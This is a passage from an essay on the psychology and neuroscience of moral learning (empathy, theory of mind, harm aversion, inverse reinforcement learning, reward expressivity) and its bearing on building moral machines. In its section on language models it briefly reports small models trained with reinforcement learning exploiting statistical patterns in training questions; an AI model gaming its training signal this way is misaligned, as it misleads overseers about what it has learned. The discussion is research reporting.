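The choices alone leave some doubt about when preference enters. Fornari and colleagues acknowledge that people who stored unweighted values but kept applying their old weights on the eleventh trial would have chosen in almost the same way. Repeatedly removing an outcome may also have taught participants to keep the two outcomes apart. Still, a single running total for each symbol can't explain the results. A child needs the same kind of separate records to predict a victim's distress independently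 of a teacher's anger. People may keep such records without planning through every possible consequence, which would reconcile this result with Lockwood and colleagues' finding that people rely more on model-free learning when others are at risk.

In the scans, a network that responds when people see others in pain carried prediction errors for the shocks, and the strength of this signal did not measurably depend on how much the person cared about money. In the lower part of the vmPFC, however, a milder shock than expected produced a larger signal in people who gave shocks more weight. This suggests that less considerate people register another person's pain much as more considerate people do, but give it less weight when they choose. Only three of the laboratory participants clearly favoured the lucrative symbol, though, and with 25 people in the scanner, the researchers could not rule out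 a weak link between the network's signal and how much people cared about money.

The weights also predicted behaviour in another task, in which the laboratory participants could give up some or all of €6 to reduce the next shock to a victim. Those with a higher weight on shocks gave more. Their scores on a standard empathy questionnaire did not predict their donations, which is a reason for caution about any study that measures empathy by asking people how empathic they are, including the 2016 study of learning for strangers.

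### Rats that change levers

Some rats also avoid hurting others, and a wish to impress the experimenter can't explain their behaviour. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) let 24 rats choose between two levers that each gave a sugar pellet, and recorded which lever each rat preferred. They then changed the preferred lever so that pressing it also gave a rat in the next compartment a one-second shock through the floor.

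Nine of the 24 rats clearly switched away from the lever that shocked their neighbour, where chance would produce about one. They cut their use of it by between 25% and 80%. Six rats skipped some trials, and one of these gave up 32 of a possible 60 pellets. In a control group of eight, the neighbours received shocks at times unrelated to the lever presses, and none of the rats switched. The neighbour's distress alone was not enough to cause switching, so the switchers must have connected it with their own actions. They changed most in the first session, when the neighbour's reaction was still a surprise, as we would expect if prediction errors drove the change.

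The rats, too, were less likely to give up the harmful lever when it gave more food. When it gave two pellets and the other lever gave one, three of seven rats switched, but none of 11 did when it gave three. Habit also mattered, as rats with about 480 extra training trials did not switch as a group, much like rats that keep pressing for food when they are full.

The researchers then used a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, which contains cells that respond both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's. The rats stopped avoiding the harmful lever. Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats* that nobody knows whether the rats acted from selfish or altruistic motives. A rat that merely dislikes squealing would also change levers. Unlike most people in the money experiments, rats seem to put themselves first. In *Rat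 behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, they avoided pressing a lever much more often when it would shock them than when it would shock another rat.

### Is the response learned or innate?

Blair and Byrnes both start from an innate reaction to signs of distress. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, has proposed that empathy may instead begin as a mistake in learning. An animal can't experience every situation, so its brain must learn to predict reward in new ones. It predicts from its model of the world, which represents an injury in much the same way no matter who is hurt. A predictor trained only on the animal's own injuries may therefore respond to someone else's.

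Imagine a predictor that has learned from two kinds of experience, the animal's own injury (a reward of −10) and its own comfort (a reward of 0). The body was the animal's own in both cases, so the only useful clue was whether there was an injury. The predictor then meets a new case:

| Situation | Reward predicted | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| Own injury | −10 | −10 |
| Own comfort | 0 | 0 |
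| Another's injury | −10 | 0 |

The animal briefly reacts to the other's injury as if it were its own, even though its reward function is purely selfish. If this is how empathy starts, a machine that learns from reward might acquire a basic form of it without anyone programming it in.

The main objection also comes from the last row. The predicted pain never arrives, so every time produces a prediction error of +10, and the predictor should learn that only its own injuries hurt. People don't go on expecting to taste chocolate when they watch a friend eat it, but adults still wince when they see a stranger punched in the stomach.

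Millidge replies that the response often does fade, since people become hardened to suffering they see every day. Where it lasts, other circuits may turn the false prediction into a real reward or punishment, perhaps depending on whether the sufferer is a friend or an enemy. That would solve the problem, but the idea would lose much of its appeal. If evolution had to supply a circuit to sustain the response, a learner without that circuit would lose its empathy as its predictions improved.

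Animal evidence supports both the view that empathy is learned and the view that it is innate. The 24 rats in Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues' main group had all received a few shocks beforehand. In a separate group of 14 that had not, only two switched, which could have been chance. *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice Are Triggered by Recognition of a Shared Experience* likewise links a mouse's fear at another's shocks to its own past shocks. Millidge's theory predicts this, because a predictor can't generalise from pain the animal has never felt, but an innate response could also need experience to bring it out. *Empathy Is Moderated by Genetic Background in Mice* (Chen, Panksepp and Lahvis, 2009) supports the innate view, finding that the strength of a mouse's response to others' distress depends substantially on its genes. However, those genes might build an empathy circuit, or they might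 only affect how well the mouse learns.

Learning can change how strongly people empathize. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, had women watch videos of people in pain and see how bad another viewer supposedly felt. The women's own ratings rose in the group that saw stronger reactions than their own and fell in the group that saw weaker ones. A model based on prediction errors, the differences between the reactions they expected and those they saw, described these changes. The effect carried over to sufferers they had not seen before. In the brain-imaging study, women who saw stronger reactions became willing to give a victim 26 minutes of help instead of 21, but those who saw weaker reactions did not become less willing to help. Because the participants were adults who already had empathy, the experiments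 can't show where it came from.

A better test would repeatedly expose an animal to another's distress, with no consequences for itself and no way to avoid noticing. If the response is only a false prediction, it should disappear. If distress is a primary reward, the response should last about as long as the response to another innately unpleasant stimulus, such as a loud noise. Researchers could also raise animals that had never felt a certain kind of pain and test how they react to signs of it in others, or look for a path from the sound of a cry to the brain's reward signals that bypasses learned concepts. Training artificial agents on purely selfish rewards would show whether Millidge's effect can occur and how long it lasts, but not whether it occurs in humans. I can't give a precise estimate, but a mixture seems most likely, in which learning extends an innate reaction to simple signs,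 such as crying, to people and misfortunes that evolution could not have anticipated.

### The limits of empathy as a moral guide

People feel more empathy for members of their own group than for outsiders, and more for animals closely related to us than for distant ones. In Millidge's theory, this happens because the more similar a creature is to us, the more our brains represent its pain like our own. An evolutionary theory explains it equally well, since our ancestors gained more from helping relatives and allies.

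The response to others' pain can also be suppressed or reversed. A brain-recording study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents found an early response to the pain of both groups, then suppression of the response to the other side's pain. People sometimes even enjoy a rival's suffering. The harm-aversion model cannot represent this, because at its lowest setting, κ = 0, a person is indifferent to the victim and would never pay to hurt anyone. Describing spite would require a negative weight on another's pain.

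A learner can also avoid the discomfort of empathy by looking away. The child who finds crying unpleasant can grab the toy and run out of earshot, which raises the total reward from −3 to 2. Reinforcement learning will produce this behavior as readily as kindness, because the reward depends on hearing the crying and not on the other child's welfare. Fornari and colleagues showed participants the victim's face after every choice, but people who buy cheap clothes or eat meat rarely get such feedback.

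In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom bases a general criticism of affective empathy on such failings. He compares it to a spotlight that shows us one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. It also fails to scale with the number of victims, so a thousand deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than one. Bloom cites an experiment in which people who imagined a sick girl's feelings became more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who presumably needed treatment more. He recommends compassion, which he defines as caring about people without sharing their pain, together with reasoning about what will help them most.

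One reply is that we can direct empathy towards different people. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a more empathic social circle would make people more empathic, even towards strangers. But social influence can also narrow empathy, and leaders who want a war can direct it towards their own side's victims. Widening empathy also doesn't make it proportional to the number of people affected.

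A better reply to Bloom is that empathy may be how people become compassionate in the first place. Someone weighing harms and benefits must already count other people's suffering as a harm, and may learn to do so through vicarious distress in childhood. On Blair's theory, this learning fails in people with psychopathy. Bloom could accept this and still say that adults should not consult their feelings when they decide whom to help. His criticism of empathy is persuasive when applied to making decisions, but much less so when applied to learning values. Even so, a value learned from a biased signal may keep the bias, and suffering that a person never hears about produces no prediction errors to correct it.

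### Should a copy have the same biases?

*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* argues that a machine's morality will be cold unless it has our idiosyncrasies as well as our empathy. To copy human morality faithfully, those idiosyncrasies must include our biases, because a system that cared equally about everyone might be morally better than we are but would predict our behaviour badly.

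But people also notice these biases and sometimes correct them. They give to charities overseas, set up waiting lists so that the most appealing patient does not go first, and feel ashamed of having enjoyed an enemy's pain. A system that copied only the biases would lack this part of human morality. One could test for this capacity by telling the system that it had favoured someone nearby over someone in greater need, then checking whether its later choices changed, as people's sometimes do.

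Copying the mechanism of human empathy might not reproduce human biases. If people extend empathy to others based on similarity to themselves, a machine that learned empathy the same way would empathize most with whatever its world model represented as most like itself, which might be another machine.

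## Inferring what other people believe and intend

An observer who feels Nathan's pain still doesn't know whether anyone is to blame for it. The same injury can come from malice, carelessness or bad luck, and to tell these apart the observer needs theory of mind. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, used short stories that separate what a person believes from what happens. In one story, Steve and Nathan are restocking a storeroom. Steve fills the top shelves while Nathan works below, and Steve puts a box on a shelf. The story comes in four versions:

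| Case | What Steve believes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | The shelf will hold | It holds |
| Accidental harm | The shelf will hold | It breaks and hurts Nathan |
| Attempted harm | The shelf will break | It holds |
| Intentional harm | The shelf will break | It breaks and hurts Nathan |

A learner that stored only outcomes would treat accidental harm like intentional harm and would not count a failed attempt to harm someone as wrong. Most adults judge a failed attempt more harshly than an accident.

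Negligence is harder to place in the table. Suppose Steve thinks the shelf will hold, but only because he ignored a loud creak. His belief and the outcome are the same as in the accident, yet most people would blame him more. They compare what he believed with what a careful person would have believed in his place, so they need a standard of reasonable care as well as an inference about what Steve believed.

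### Interfering with judgments of intention

When people think about what others believe, activity rises in several brain regions, including the right temporoparietal junction, which lies above and behind the right ear. Brain imaging can't show whether moral judgment depends on that activity, so in 2010 Liane Young, Rebecca Saxe and their colleagues disrupted the region with a magnetic field, which briefly stops nearby cells from firing normally.

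MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* describes two experiments. In the first, volunteers received 25 minutes of magnetic stimulation and then rated the actions of characters in stories from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In the second, they received half-second bursts at the moment of judgment. In one story, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she is unharmed. In both experiments, volunteers found failed attempts like this more permissible when stimulation disrupted the right temporoparietal junction than when it disrupted a nearby region, though their judgments did not reverse.

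These experiments had only eight and 12 participants. *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior* (Soutschek and Mattes, 2025) gives a better estimate of the effect's size, from a meta-analysis of studies that stimulated the region magnetically or electrically. On average, stimulation shifted moral judgments by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.57). If scores follow a bell curve, someone who received the stimulation would have about a 60% chance of differing in the expected direction from someone who did not.

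The direction of the effect is less settled than its existence. If stimulation makes people neglect beliefs, they should judge accidents more harshly and attempts more leniently, but Young's team found a reliable change only for attempts. *Increasing the role of belief information in moral judgments* reports the opposite pattern, in which a weak current meant to make the region more active led people to assign less blame for accidents but did not change their judgments of attempts. Leloup and colleagues used a current meant to make the region less active. At a low strength, it made judgments of accidents slightly harsher, but this change was only marginally significant. At a higher strength, it made them clearly more lenient.

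Leloup and colleagues suggest that the region does several jobs, such as tracking false beliefs, registering a wish to do harm and taking account of excuses, and that different questions and stories engage different ones. That may be right, but an explanation with three parts can fit almost any mixture of results. In May 2026, *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* described the brain dynamics behind our harsher view of intentional harm as still debated. The stimulation studies are decent evidence that moral judgment uses the region, but they provide little evidence about the computation it performs.

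### Working backwards from actions to goals

One proposal for that computation comes from engineering. An ordinary reinforcement learner starts with a reward function and works out how to act. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. As a theory of how people read minds, it says that an observer considers several possible goals and asks how likely each one would make the actions they saw:

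P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the actions. P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

To estimate P(actions | goal), the observer has to imagine how someone with that goal would plan. Researchers commonly assume that people usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes, with the probability of an action proportional to e raised to its value. Suppose Steve can put a box on any of three shelves, one of which is above Nathan. If he only wants to store the box, the shelves are equally good, and he picks the one above Nathan with probability 1/3. If he wants to hurt Nathan, that shelf is worth 3 and the others 0,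 so he picks it with probability e³/(e³ + 2), or about 0.91.

Say the observer starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that Steve wants to hurt Nathan, and then watches him do three things. The probabilities for the second and third are simply assumed:

| What Steve does | Probability if he wants to hurt Nathan | Probability if he only wants to store the box | Observer's belief that he wants to hurt Nathan |
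|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the shelf above Nathan | 0.91 | 0.33 | 5% |
| Waits until Nathan kneels under it | 0.80 | 0.05 | 47% |
| Takes down a notice saying the shelf is broken | 0.50 | 0.01 | 98% |

For the first step, for example, the two products are 0.02 × 0.91 = 0.018 and 0.98 × 0.33 = 0.323, and 0.018 is about 5% of their sum. Nothing in the table depends on whether the shelf breaks, so the observer can reach the same conclusion about a successful attack and a failed one.

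Steve's beliefs matter as well as his goals. If the notice is in a language he can't read, he is about equally likely to take it down whichever goal he has, so the observer's estimate should stay at 47%. To explain his behavior fully, the observer has to infer what Steve wants and what he knows at the same time, which takes a lot more computation.

The formula also shows how two people can watch the same events and disagree. An observer who already distrusted Steve and started at 20% would reach 92% after the second action, when the first observer was still undecided. This reasoning can be consistent and still unfair to Steve if the initial distrust came from prejudice.

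### Learning how much someone minds hurting others

People also learn about someone's character from a series of choices. In the experiments that Yu and colleagues describe, participants watched two agents repeatedly decide whether to take extra money in return for giving a stranger extra electric shocks. Participants predicted each choice and then saw whether they were right. Every few trials, they rated the agent from "nasty" to "nice". The "good" agent required more than five times as much money per shock as the "bad" one.

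The model of how participants learned reuses the formula for people's own choices, with its harm-aversion weight between 0 and 1. The observer doesn't know the agent's weight and holds a best guess, μ, which gives the value of the harmful option to the agent:

V = (1 − μ)Δm − μΔs

As before, Δm is the extra money and Δs the extra shocks. The observer turns V into a predicted probability that the agent will accept. After seeing the choice, the observer updates the guess, in simplified form, like this:

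μ(new) = μ(old) + σ × δ

Here δ is the prediction error, and σ is the observer's uncertainty about the agent. Suppose μ is 0.5 and the agent is offered £8 for five shocks. Then V is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and the observer expects the agent to accept with a probability of about 0.82, but the agent refuses. If we count the error as 0.82, an observer with σ at 0.2 raises μ to 0.66 and expects a refusal the next time. An observer with σ at 0.05 raises μ only to 0.54 and still expects the agent to accept.

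The model captured 87% of the variance in participants' predictions in the laboratory and 76% online. It outperformed the standard learning rule with a fixed learning rate, so people seem to change their minds faster when they are less sure. Participants were less sure about the bad agent than about the good one, and revised their opinion of it more readily. Yu and colleagues think this could make forgiveness easier, because a few decent choices can repair a bad reputation. When participants instead predicted how many points people would score at basketball, they were equally sure about good and poor players. The asymmetry therefore doesn't seem to apply to everything we learn about others, but one comparison with basketball is weak evidence that it is specific to morality.

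People's inferences about someone's character then affect how they judge that person's acts. In a related study, participants blamed agents more for choices that caused more pain and less for choices that earned more money, and both pain and money affected blame more when the agent was bad. Judgments of blame also enter people's own decisions. When participants in a scanner considered shocking someone for money, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex was higher for choices that other people had rated as more blameworthy. People seem to anticipate how an observer would judge them, and perhaps this use of theory of mind lowers the value they place on the money.

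The update rule looks like reinforcement learning, but here δ is the observer's error in predicting what the agent would do. The observer needn't gain anything from the agent's choice, so this kind of learning requires no reward, except perhaps the satisfaction of being right.

### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

An agent's character is easier to learn when a single number describes it, as in the laboratory. Elsewhere, someone may refuse money out of kindness, because they are rich, or because they misread the offer. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation does not determine what that person wants.

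They describe a person as a pair, a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees the person's behaviour, π, and wants to recover their reward function, *R*. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A boy who keeps grabbing toys and making other children cry may enjoy the crying and be good at getting what he wants. Or he may hate it and always pick the action that is worst for his own aims. Both explanations predict every grab he will ever make, so watching him for longer can't show which is true.

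The second explanation is silly, and the natural response is to prefer simpler ones. The main result is that this doesn't work. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour contains all the information needed to compute it. So no pair can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself.
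2. Some absurd pairs add almost nothing to that program. One has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that ignores rewards and just produces the behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.
4. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner takes only a few more symbols. So the boy who hates crying and always fails is about as simple as the boy who enjoys it and succeeds.
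5. A sensible explanation also has to specify where people go wrong and by how much, which takes extra information. It will probably be longer than the absurd ones.

The first four steps are proved, given a reasonable programming language. The fifth is a conjecture. The evidence offered for it is that humans have a huge number of biases and that no one, over a very long time, has found a simple rule for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

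Irrationality isn't even necessary for the confusion. In one of their examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think that she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better cards. If we could look inside Alice's head we might be able to tell, but only if we already knew which signals in her brain stood for what. (In practice we would watch her in other hands, but we would interpret those with plenty of assumptions too.)

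To infer people's goals from their behaviour, an observer needs assumptions about how people plan, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. The strongest is that people always do what is best for their goals. This makes the inference easy but often wrong. For example, the observer would conclude that someone who forgot to visit a friend in hospital didn't want to go. Allowing for random slips is better, but it fails when people repeat the same mistake, because the observer will interpret the pattern as a preference. Researchers have had some success with adding particular biases, such as short-sightedness, and inferring these along with the person's goals. A more flexible method starts with a model of a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data. Each of these methods works only to the extent that its assumptions are true.

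People manage this well enough in daily life, and they often agree about who meant what. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we did not learn from observation. I think some of these assumptions may come from our own experience. Someone who has forgotten an appointment they badly wanted to keep knows that people can forget things they care about. Such experience would be a useful guide because other people plan much as we do. A machine that planned very differently from us could not rely on its own experience to understand us. People do not agree completely, but their differences can follow a pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

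The theorem applies to every observer, including humans, so it is not an argument against reward learning in particular. But it means that a learner can't learn other people's motives from their behaviour alone, however much of it there is. Whoever builds the learner has to supply whatever else it needs or find a source for it.

### Understanding minds and caring about them

A person can correctly infer that Steve meant to hurt Nathan and not be bothered by it. Researchers often compare autism with psychopathy to show that understanding others and caring about them can occur separately. On the usual account, autistic people have difficulty working out what others think but care about them, while people with psychopathy understand others well but don't care about them.

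In 2010 Alice Jones, Essi Viding and their colleagues compared boys with autism and boys with psychopathic tendencies. The autistic boys had more trouble with questions about what other people were thinking. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did not, but they were less concerned about the consequences of hurting someone.

Joseph Moran, Liane Young and their colleagues found in 2011 that autistic adults, unlike other adults, did not reliably judge accidental harm more leniently than attempted harm. They seemed to give too little weight to the person's innocent intention. The next year, Young and another group reported that offenders with psychopathy judged accidental harm more leniently than other offenders did. Excusing an accident requires holding back a bad feeling about the harm, and people with psychopathy may have less of that feeling to hold back.

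The autistic adults in Moran's study had passed a standard test of whether they understood false beliefs. They could work out what someone thought but had difficulty using that knowledge when the outcome was bad. This fits poorly with the idea of "mind-blindness", which the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen made popular. Its best-known support is a 1985 experiment in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. When asked where Sally would look, 16 of 20 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was, while most of the other children answered correctly.

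Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued in 2019 that the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind has failed empirically. Many of the original findings did not replicate, the tests rely heavily on language skills, and different tests of theory of mind often disagree with one another. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, raises a different objection, that the misunderstanding goes both ways, since non-autistic people are also bad at reading autistic people. We should expect this if observers use themselves as a model for others.

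In a 2018 study, Lindsey Drayton and colleagues found that offenders with psychopathy could take another person's viewpoint when asked, but did so less automatically than other offenders. Someone who can work out what others think but seldom does may do a lot of harm without intending it.

Brain stimulation studies provide weak evidence that theory of mind and empathy are separate capacities. Soutschek and Mattes found that stimulating the temporoparietal junction affected performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.30 standard deviations, while the effect on empathy was 0.17 and could have been chance. But the two confidence intervals overlap a lot, and only 12 of the 160 effects they pooled concerned empathy. I think the overall evidence supports a partial separation. It is enough to show that improving a machine's understanding of other minds would not by itself make the machine care, but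 too inconsistent for us to treat autism or psychopathy as the absence of a single module.

### How the use of intentions changes with age

Young children judge blame differently from adults. They may think a woman who accidentally makes her friend ill is very much to blame, even though she meant no harm. Lockwood and colleagues propose that people give more weight to intentions as they grow up, then shift back towards outcomes in old age.

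Good evidence for the first part comes from a version of the Ultimatum Game in which the proposer, who divides the money, has only two options. In one condition, the proposer keeps 8 and offers 2 when they could have split the money equally. Players of every age tend to reject this offer. In another condition, both options are to keep 8 and offer 2, so the proposer could not be fair. Older children and adolescents accept this offer more often than younger children do. The money is the same in both conditions, so the change must come from how they see the proposer's choice. Activity in the temporoparietal junction and part of the lateral prefrontal cortex also increased with age, along with this sensitivity to intentions.

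Lockwood and colleagues link this to how people learn. People rely more on model-based learning as they grow from childhood to adulthood, then shift back toward model-free learning in old age. Their use of theory of mind in moral decisions seems to rise and fall at roughly the same ages. The two are plausibly related, because working out what a proposer could have done instead requires a model of the proposer's situation, whereas a model-free learner would record only that it got 2.

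But two abilities may rise and fall together because of a common cause, such as changes in working memory, without either depending on the other. The review also treats following social norms as a sign of model-based learning, although people can follow a norm out of habit. And when studies compare people of different ages, a difference between generations can look like an effect of ageing, which is one reason to follow the same people for decades.

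### Can reward teach a machine to understand minds?

Silver and colleagues hypothesised that reward is enough for social intelligence. If so, a machine should acquire theory of mind because understanding others helps it get more reward. But the systems that have come closest to theory of mind mostly learned it by predicting what others would do.

An early example is the network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). It watched simple artificial agents move around small grids and learned to predict their next steps. It got no reward for anything the agents did. Some of the agents could see only the squares near them. If one of these agents wanted an object that had moved while out of its sight, the network predicted that the agent would still head for the old place, which is roughly the prediction a child has to make in the test with Sally's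 marble. Nobody had programmed in the idea of a false belief. The grids were tiny and the network saw a great many examples, so this shows only that prediction can be sufficient in a simple world.

Language models also learn mainly by prediction at first. Keeping track of what each character knows helps them predict the next word of a story. In 2025 several groups studied what reinforcement learning could add. Yi-Long Lu and colleagues rewarded small models for correctly answering 3,200 questions about who believed what, including what one person thinks a second person thinks a third person believes. Their largest model, with seven billion parameters, scored 84.5% on one demanding test and beat some much larger models. It also seemed to reason about the characters' beliefs step by step. Models with three billion parameters or fewer improved too, but their written reasoning shrank to almost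 nothing. Training models to copy the correct answers often worked as well as rewarding them.

Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam were more pessimistic in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their models improved on questions like those they had trained on, but not on other kinds. With longer training, the models exploited statistical patterns in the training questions, and their performance on other kinds stayed the same or got worse. The two groups used different tests, so both results may be right. Both groups also used small models, so we can't infer from their results how the much stronger systems of 2026 would respond to the same training.

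Neither experiment shows whether reward alone is enough, because the models had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing. The reward was also unusual because it was given for prediction, with a model getting 1 for correctly saying where Sally will look and 0 otherwise. With a reward like that, the two explanations hardly differ.

A fairer test would train agents from scratch, with no human text, in a world where they had to deal with others who had different knowledge and goals. The agents would be rewarded only for something other than inferring beliefs, such as finding food. Researchers would then check whether the agents could anticipate a false belief in a situation where doing so had never affected their reward. If they could, reward would have produced something like a general theory of mind. The results from Diplomacy suggest that agents trained only with each other would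 probably learn to understand each other much better than they understand people.

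## Combining the parts, and what a single reward can express

To judge Steve fairly when the shelf breaks, an onlooker has to feel bad about Nathan's injury, work out what Steve believed, and let that belief change the feeling. A machine with good copies of human empathy and theory of mind would still misjudge Steve if the two did not affect each other as they do in people. The argument from complexity is most persuasive when it concerns these connections, because moral cognition uses general-purpose systems that constantly shape one another, and copying each system separately could fail to reproduce how they work together.

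### No moral module

In 2003 William Casebeer and Patricia Churchland argued that the brain is unlikely to contain a "moral module" devoted to morality. They thought moral decisions probably draw on many brain systems, and that explaining them would first require much more basic research into how brains plan and decide. The evidence since then has mostly supported them. The vmPFC helps people make choices about food as well as decisions about people's lives, the striatum supports learning about shocks to oneself and to strangers, and nobody has found a region that handles only moral problems.

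That alone doesn't make moral cognition hard to copy, since engineers often build complicated machines from general-purpose parts. Better evidence comes from people whose brain systems have been disconnected. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Miller and colleagues found in 2010 that such patients tend to judge an act by its outcome and to excuse failed attempts to do harm. Both halves still work, but information about intentions apparently doesn't reach the half that makes the judgment. Connections may also explain why damage in different places can make people antisocial. Darby and colleagues reported in 2017 that the places most reliably involved have links to the amygdala or to the pathway between the frontal cortex and the striatum.

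The systems also train one another. A child's distress at another child's crying helps set the value of grabbing, and that value guides what the child does and learns next. People who suffer vmPFC damage as adults keep much of the moral knowledge they had already acquired, whereas those injured as small children may never acquire it. A faithful copy of human moral cognition might therefore have to develop these systems in the same order.

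This counts heavily against building a moral machine from modules that engineers design separately. It counts less against learning, because training can adjust all the parts of a learner together, as AlphaZero's training did for openings, tactics and endgames. But a learner will acquire the right connections only if its reward depends on them. If it got one reward for sympathy with injured people and another for correct answers about beliefs, nothing in its training would teach it to excuse Steve.

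### Learning which method to trust

When a stored dislike of pushing people conflicts with a prediction that pushing will save five, the brain has to settle the conflict somehow. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023) proposed that people learn how to do this by reinforcement. They described their model in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The model contains a controller that chooses between two methods of deciding, following a moral rule or weighing costs and benefits. After each decision, the person judges how right it was, and the controller updates the value of the method that produced it:

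Q(method) ← Q(method) + α[m − Q(method)]

Here *m* is the person's own moral evaluation of the decision. Suppose someone values both methods at 50 out of 100, breaks a promise because doing so will help more people, and later rates that decision 90. With α at 0.25, the value of weighing costs and benefits rises to 60. If the next dilemma is about lying, the person will lean towards weighing costs and benefits even without any relevant experience.

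*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) tested the theory in four experiments with 2,328 people. Each person faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders, and saw the outcome of each choice. For a random half, weighing costs and benefits always turned out well and following the rule always turned out badly. For the others, it was the reverse. In the first experiment, the share of cost–benefit choices rose from 52% to 68% in the group where those choices turned out well, and fell from 56% to 44% in the group where they turned out badly.

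In the fourth experiment, participants took part an average of two hours later in what looked like an unrelated study by different researchers. Those who had learned about the methods still differed in their moral convictions and in how they divided donations between charities, so they weren't just trying to please the experimenters. In the second experiment, however, learning about methods best explained the choices of 89% of the people for whom cost–benefit reasoning succeeded, but only 28% of those for whom following rules did. Most of the second group seemed to learn whether to act or to leave things alone. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because there are many rules but only one method of weighing costs and benefits, and people can infer little about "do not kill" from the success of "tell the truth".

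In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (2025), Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues tested whether people store a value for each method or build a model of where it leads. The researchers had 130 people direct a runaway wagon 125 times. One track led to a reservoir, where the wagon might infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of them. The other was closed, and a colleague working on it might die. Rules favoured the reservoir, while minimising expected deaths favoured the closed track. In 30% of trials, a computer error sent the wagon the wrong way.

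| What the computer did | Repeated the choice after a good outcome | Repeated the choice after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the order | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Sent the wagon the wrong way | 88.6% | 88.7% |

A purely model-free learner would show the same gap in both rows, and a purely model-based learner would reverse the gap after an error. The participants fell in between, which suggests a mixture of the two, though the effects were small. The dilemma also never changed, so participants may have learned about the two railway tracks rather than about moral methods.

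These experiments provide reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning can acquire at least one of the connections between moral systems. But the reward in the model is the person's own moral evaluation, so the model presupposes much of moral cognition. It can explain why someone comes to trust rules more than calculation, but not why that person considers a death a bad outcome.

*Resource rational contractualism* proposes instead that morality aims at arrangements that everyone affected would agree to. Since people can't negotiate every encounter, they approximate that agreement with rules and reasoning about consequences, which take less effort than negotiating. If this is right, a controller that learns only from good and bad outcomes will sometimes learn the wrong lesson, because an outcome can be good on balance even though some of the people affected would never have accepted it.

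### The reward hypothesis and the forgetful judge

The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. It implies that if a designer knew exactly how a moral agent should behave, a reward could always express that behaviour. This is a claim about which goals a reward can represent, unlike the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which is about which abilities a learner will acquire.

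The hypothesis is trivially true for some goals. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, a designer who wants one particular policy can reward the actions that policy would take. But moral requirements often permit several policies and forbid the rest. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state and action, not on history. They proved that for some tasks, no Markov reward makes the acceptable policies better than the unacceptable ones.

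Take a judge who has to sentence two offenders whose crimes and circumstances are identical. The judge may be lenient or severe but must treat them alike. Suppose a designer gives a separate reward for each decision, with 3 for leniency and 1 for severity towards the first offender, and 2 for leniency and 4 for severity towards the second:

| First offender | Second offender | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
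| Lenient | Lenient | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Severe | Severe | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Lenient | Severe | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Severe | Lenient | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The two equal policies tie, as they should, but one of the unequal policies beats them both. Other numbers don't help. Let the rewards be *a* for leniency and *b* for severity towards the first offender, and *c* and *d* for the second. Then

(a + c) + (b + d) = (a + d) + (b + c)

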